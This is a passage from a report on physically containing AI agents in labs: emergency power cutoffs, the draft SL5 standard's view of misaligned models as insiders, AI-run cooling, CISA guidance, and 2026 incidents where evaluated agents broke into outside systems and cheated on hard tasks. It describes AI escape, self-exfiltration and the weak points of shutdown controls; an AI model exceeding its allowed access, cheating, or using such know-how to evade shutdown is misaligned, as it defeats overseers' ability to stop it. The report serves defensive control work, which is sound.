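Cutting the power takes planning, because the UPS and generators would keep the servers on if staff only disconnected the building from the grid. Staff have to cut the supply between the UPS and the servers. They may be able to do this over the network, one rack at a time, through the power distribution units. A hand-operated breaker or emergency switch may turn off a whole room, but it works even when the network doesn't.

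A lab will be more willing to use the networked method because it interrupts less work. But the networked method is least trustworthy when staff suspect that the agent has reached more of the network than it should have, so a lab also needs the manual method.

Staff must also be able to enter the room, which normally depends on the badge system. A mechanical key removes that dependence, but the lab then has to guard the key.

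In a leased data center, the landlord may control the power and some of the doors, so the lease should specify who can order an emergency shutdown and how quickly the landlord's staff must carry it out. An agent may also run on servers in several buildings, so shutting down one building might not stop it.

An off switch also gives saboteurs a way to interrupt a training run. A two-person rule would make this harder but could delay the response to a real emergency. Under the two-person rule in the draft SL5 standard, a technician alone on a night shift could not enter a protected room to turn anything off. The draft repeats NIST's warning that organizations should consider the risk of requiring two people's approval when safety requires an immediate response. Putting the switch outside the protected room would avoid the delay, but more people could then reach it.

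These points follow from how data centers work. They are reasoning, and no known incident has put them to the test.

### Misaligned models in the draft SL5 standard

The draft is one of the few security standards to mention this problem. Thiergart and colleagues write that misaligned or compromised models might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, and they call such models "a distinct form of insider threat." They think defenses against these models largely overlap with defenses against state attackers. The current version contains no measures specific to misaligned models, but the task force will probably address them in later versions.

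Some measures work the same way against a human attacker and an AI model. The hardware cap on data leaving a weight enclave would slow a model trying to copy itself out as much as it would slow a spy. The draft also confines the experiments that models write and run to environments with limited privileges, and requires labs to screen outside data for content meant to manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

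Measures designed for people work less well on AI agents. The draft sorts employees into five levels of trust and vets those at the top by interviewing them and their references. A lab can't check a model's references, although it can test a model far more often than an employee and record everything the model does. Suspending access is also harder, because a lab can suspend one employee while everyone else keeps working, but if much of its research relies on one model, suspending that model could halt the research.

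Defending against states also conflicts with containing a model. One of the draft's aims is to keep models available, which in practice means backup power, spare cooling and few ways for anyone to turn the servers off. Containment requires the lab to be able to turn the servers off quickly. A building can meet both needs if only the right people control an off switch, but a designer thinking only about saboteurs might not include one.

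The draft's rules for physical protection cover escorts, interlocking doors and stray signals, but not an emergency power shutoff. The omission is probably not a decision against having one, since the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to add most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

Leaving measures against misaligned models for later is reasonable for software, which a lab can change, but riskier for buildings. According to the draft, the construction rules a lab should follow depend on whether it is guarding only against the theft of weights and keys or also against sabotage, the theft of algorithms and "autonomy threats" (presumably models that act on their own). The draft does not say which rules autonomy threats would add, so a lab that is building now has to guess. The task force could help by publishing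 its requirements for power and doors before the rest.

### AI that runs the cooling on purpose

Some operators deliberately let AI control building equipment. In 2016 Google and its AI lab DeepMind developed a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centers, and staff decided whether to apply them. Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a new version was controlling the cooling directly at several sites.

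Every five minutes the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to AI software in the cloud. The software predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, then chose the most efficient combination that met its safety rules. The data center's own control system checked those settings against separate limits before applying them.

The system had eight safeguards, including this double check. It discarded low-confidence actions and switched to a neutral state if it broke a safety limit. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the ordinary automatic rules would take over. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than it could have used, which gave up some of the savings. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

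Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30 percent, up from 12 percent when direct control began nine months earlier. These savings were in the energy needed for a given amount of cooling, so the saving for the whole data center was much smaller.

Google gave the AI direct control after its operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Other operators will probably feel the same once a system's advice is usually good, so a lab that relies on a person approving each action should expect pressure to drop the approval.

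The AI also amazed one of its operators by learning to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. Staff who are used to an AI doing clever things they didn't expect may be slower to notice when it does something harmful.

#### Cooling systems in use in 2026

AI control of cooling is now fairly common. Meta uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to control cooling across its air-cooled data centers (Meta, 2026). Meta trained the software in a simulated data center so that its mistakes would not affect real servers. In a pilot at one site, it cut supply fan energy use by an average of 20 percent and water use by 4 percent. Most of Meta's newest AI data centers use liquid cooling, so its most advanced chips may not depend on this software.

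*5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes similar software at the data center company Equinix. The software makes small changes to airflow, and guardrails keep its recommendations within safe limits.

Phaidra's cooling software controls equipment closer to the AI chips, namely the units that distribute liquid coolant to their racks. The company tested it with Nvidia and other partners. Phaidra (2026) says it is extending the software to all the liquid-cooled data centers of CoreWeave, a cloud provider. According to GeekWire, former DeepMind staff lead Phaidra. Its chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote the 2018 account of Google's system.

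Companies' reported savings are hard to compare. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that these figures may give operators little idea of what they would save at their own sites. The best-known figure is still Google's 2016 claim that it cut cooling energy by up to 40 percent.

Phaidra calls its cooling software an AI agent, but it differs greatly from the agents that do a lab's research. Nothing in the company's description suggests that it can write programs or use other tools. There is little reason to worry that such software would turn against its operators. The larger risks are that it needs an open path for commands and that operators may come to depend on it.

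Phaidra's plans could increase that dependence. Operators often cool their data centers more than necessary so that a sudden rise in heat does no harm. Phaidra says they can safely use warmer coolant once its software smooths out these spikes, leaving more energy for computing. But if staff then had to turn the AI off, the slower ordinary controls would have less margin. The chips would probably slow down to protect themselves, so the result might be lost work rather than damage. An operator should still test the switch back to ordinary controls at the warmer temperature before relying on it.

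Some AI products only advise staff. Phaidra (2026) also sells an assistant called Prism for data center operators and technicians. Such an assistant doesn't need to be able to send commands to the equipment, but a technician who follows bad advice can do the same harm as a bad command.

### The principles that CISA and its partners published

Nine government agencies from seven countries issued joint advice on such systems on December 3, 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary and addresses owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. It uses NIST's definition of OT, so the advice also suits an AI lab's facility networks. It has four principles:

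- Understand AI, including how it can fail, and make sure that staff keep the skills to run the equipment without it.
- Consider whether AI is the right tool for the job or whether an established one would do.
- Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and with tests on other equipment before the AI touches live systems.
- Build in oversight and failsafes, so that people take part in important decisions and the equipment can return to ordinary automation or manual control.

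The agencies prefer designs in which the building's systems send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to them. This design, like a data diode, suits an AI that predicts when a pump will need repairs but not one that adjusts the cooling.

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit direct control by AI where no human is involved, though they do not rule it out. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. Approving every command is often impractical. At the pace of Google's 2018 system, someone would have to approve 288 sets of changes a day, and Phaidra's software responds too quickly for anyone to approve its commands. People control such systems mostly by setting limits in advance and being able to turn the AI off. The agencies allow for this by recommending safety thresholds and independent sensors that bring in a person when something looks wrong.

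The agencies are firmer about large language models, which power most of a lab's agents. Because these models can produce false but plausible answers, the agencies write that the models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They expect these models to run mainly on business networks, using data exported from the equipment. By this standard, a lab's agent could summarize a chiller's maintenance records but should not decide whether the chiller is safe to restart.

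Some of the advice would also help a lab investigate an incident. The agencies recommend logging an AI's actions under an identity that no person or ordinary machine uses. Without a separate identity, investigators might not be able to tell whether an agent or a technician changed a setting.

Some OT devices now come with AI built in, so a lab could have AI in its cooling equipment without its security team knowing. Owners should also find out what AI their suppliers have included. CISA suggests asking whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, and specifying when the owner can turn off its AI features.

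The agencies also tell owners to protect network diagrams, equipment lists and descriptions of how the equipment operates, which stay useful to an attacker for years. A lab has another reason to do this. If its agents can search a document system that contains building plans, they could learn things they would not know from training.

The main limitation of the principles is that they don't cover a model that works against its operators. The risks they do cover include false answers, declining accuracy, manipulation by outsiders and overreliance by staff. The draft SL5 standard names the threat of such a model but has no specific measures for it. Many of the agencies' measures would still help, as would hard-wired limits on the equipment.

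### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026 AI agents got into systems that their developers had not meant them to reach. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that during an evaluation its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). CTech reported that OpenAI was investigating further cases, in which the agents were not believed to have left the company's own network. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites.

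None of these accounts mentions a building system. The closest public evidence comes from tests such as Booz Allen's, in which AI agents moved physical equipment in an isolated lab.

The incidents are good evidence that agents can get out of the environments meant to contain them, but weaker evidence about agents that resist being stopped. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the companies largely blamed minor operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access, along with tasks so hard that the agents cheated. An agent that cheats on a test may do damage, but it isn't necessarily trying to avoid being turned off.

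The incidents also show that noticing a problem can be harder than stopping it. The response at Hugging Face worked fairly well. OpenAI's security team spotted the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's team and agents stopped it on their own systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

Anthropic took longer, finding its three incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest had happened in April, about three months before. An emergency power switch would not have helped during those months because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

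### A minor route that still deserves separation

The 2026 incidents support the view that facility networks are a minor concern in containing an agent. The agents got out through ordinary network access. An agent also depends on the building's power and cooling, so interfering with them could stop its own work. A lab that wants to prevent similar escapes should start with its test environments, the passwords it gives agents and its monitoring of what they do before turning to its chillers, especially if its time and money are limited.

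The argument for separating facility networks anyway is that staff may need to cut the power or send people into the room if other measures fail, and their ability to do so should not depend on the system they are trying to stop. An agent's need for power is also less reassuring in an emergency, when staff want to shut down the servers and the agent needs them running to continue its task.

How much weight this deserves depends on how far a lab can trust its software controls, which the 2026 incidents don't settle. Software failed to contain the agents, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that the companies were unable to stop them once they knew. If that remains true of more capable agents, a lab may never need to cut the power, but most people would want a working switch in place in case it doesn't.

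The disagreement has less effect on what a lab should do than it might seem. Keeping building controls on their own network already makes sense as a protection against human intruders, and it protects against agents at almost no extra cost. It would be hard to justify an expensive separate cooling plant because of agents alone. The measures in between are fairly cheap:

- Agents that have no job to do in the building get no accounts on its systems.
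- If an AI does run the cooling, it does nothing else, and the lab's other agents can't give it instructions.
- Staff can cut power to the servers by hand, between the UPS and the racks.
- They can also get into the room and contact each other when the badge system and the office network are down.

Separating computing equipment from building equipment is harder where AI runs the cooling, because such systems tend to connect the two. Phaidra presents their deep integration as an advantage. Its software predicts heat from the power each rack draws, and a lab might be able to get that reading from the power equipment without connecting the cooling controls to the servers. A lab that does need such a connection could limit it to the few readings the software uses.

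Staff also need to practice the shutdown procedure. Those on duty have to know who can order a shutdown, which switch turns off which servers, and what else each switch turns off. Someone who is unsure may hesitate, especially if a mistake would interrupt an expensive training run. A lab can rehearse during planned maintenance, when some servers have to be turned off anyway.
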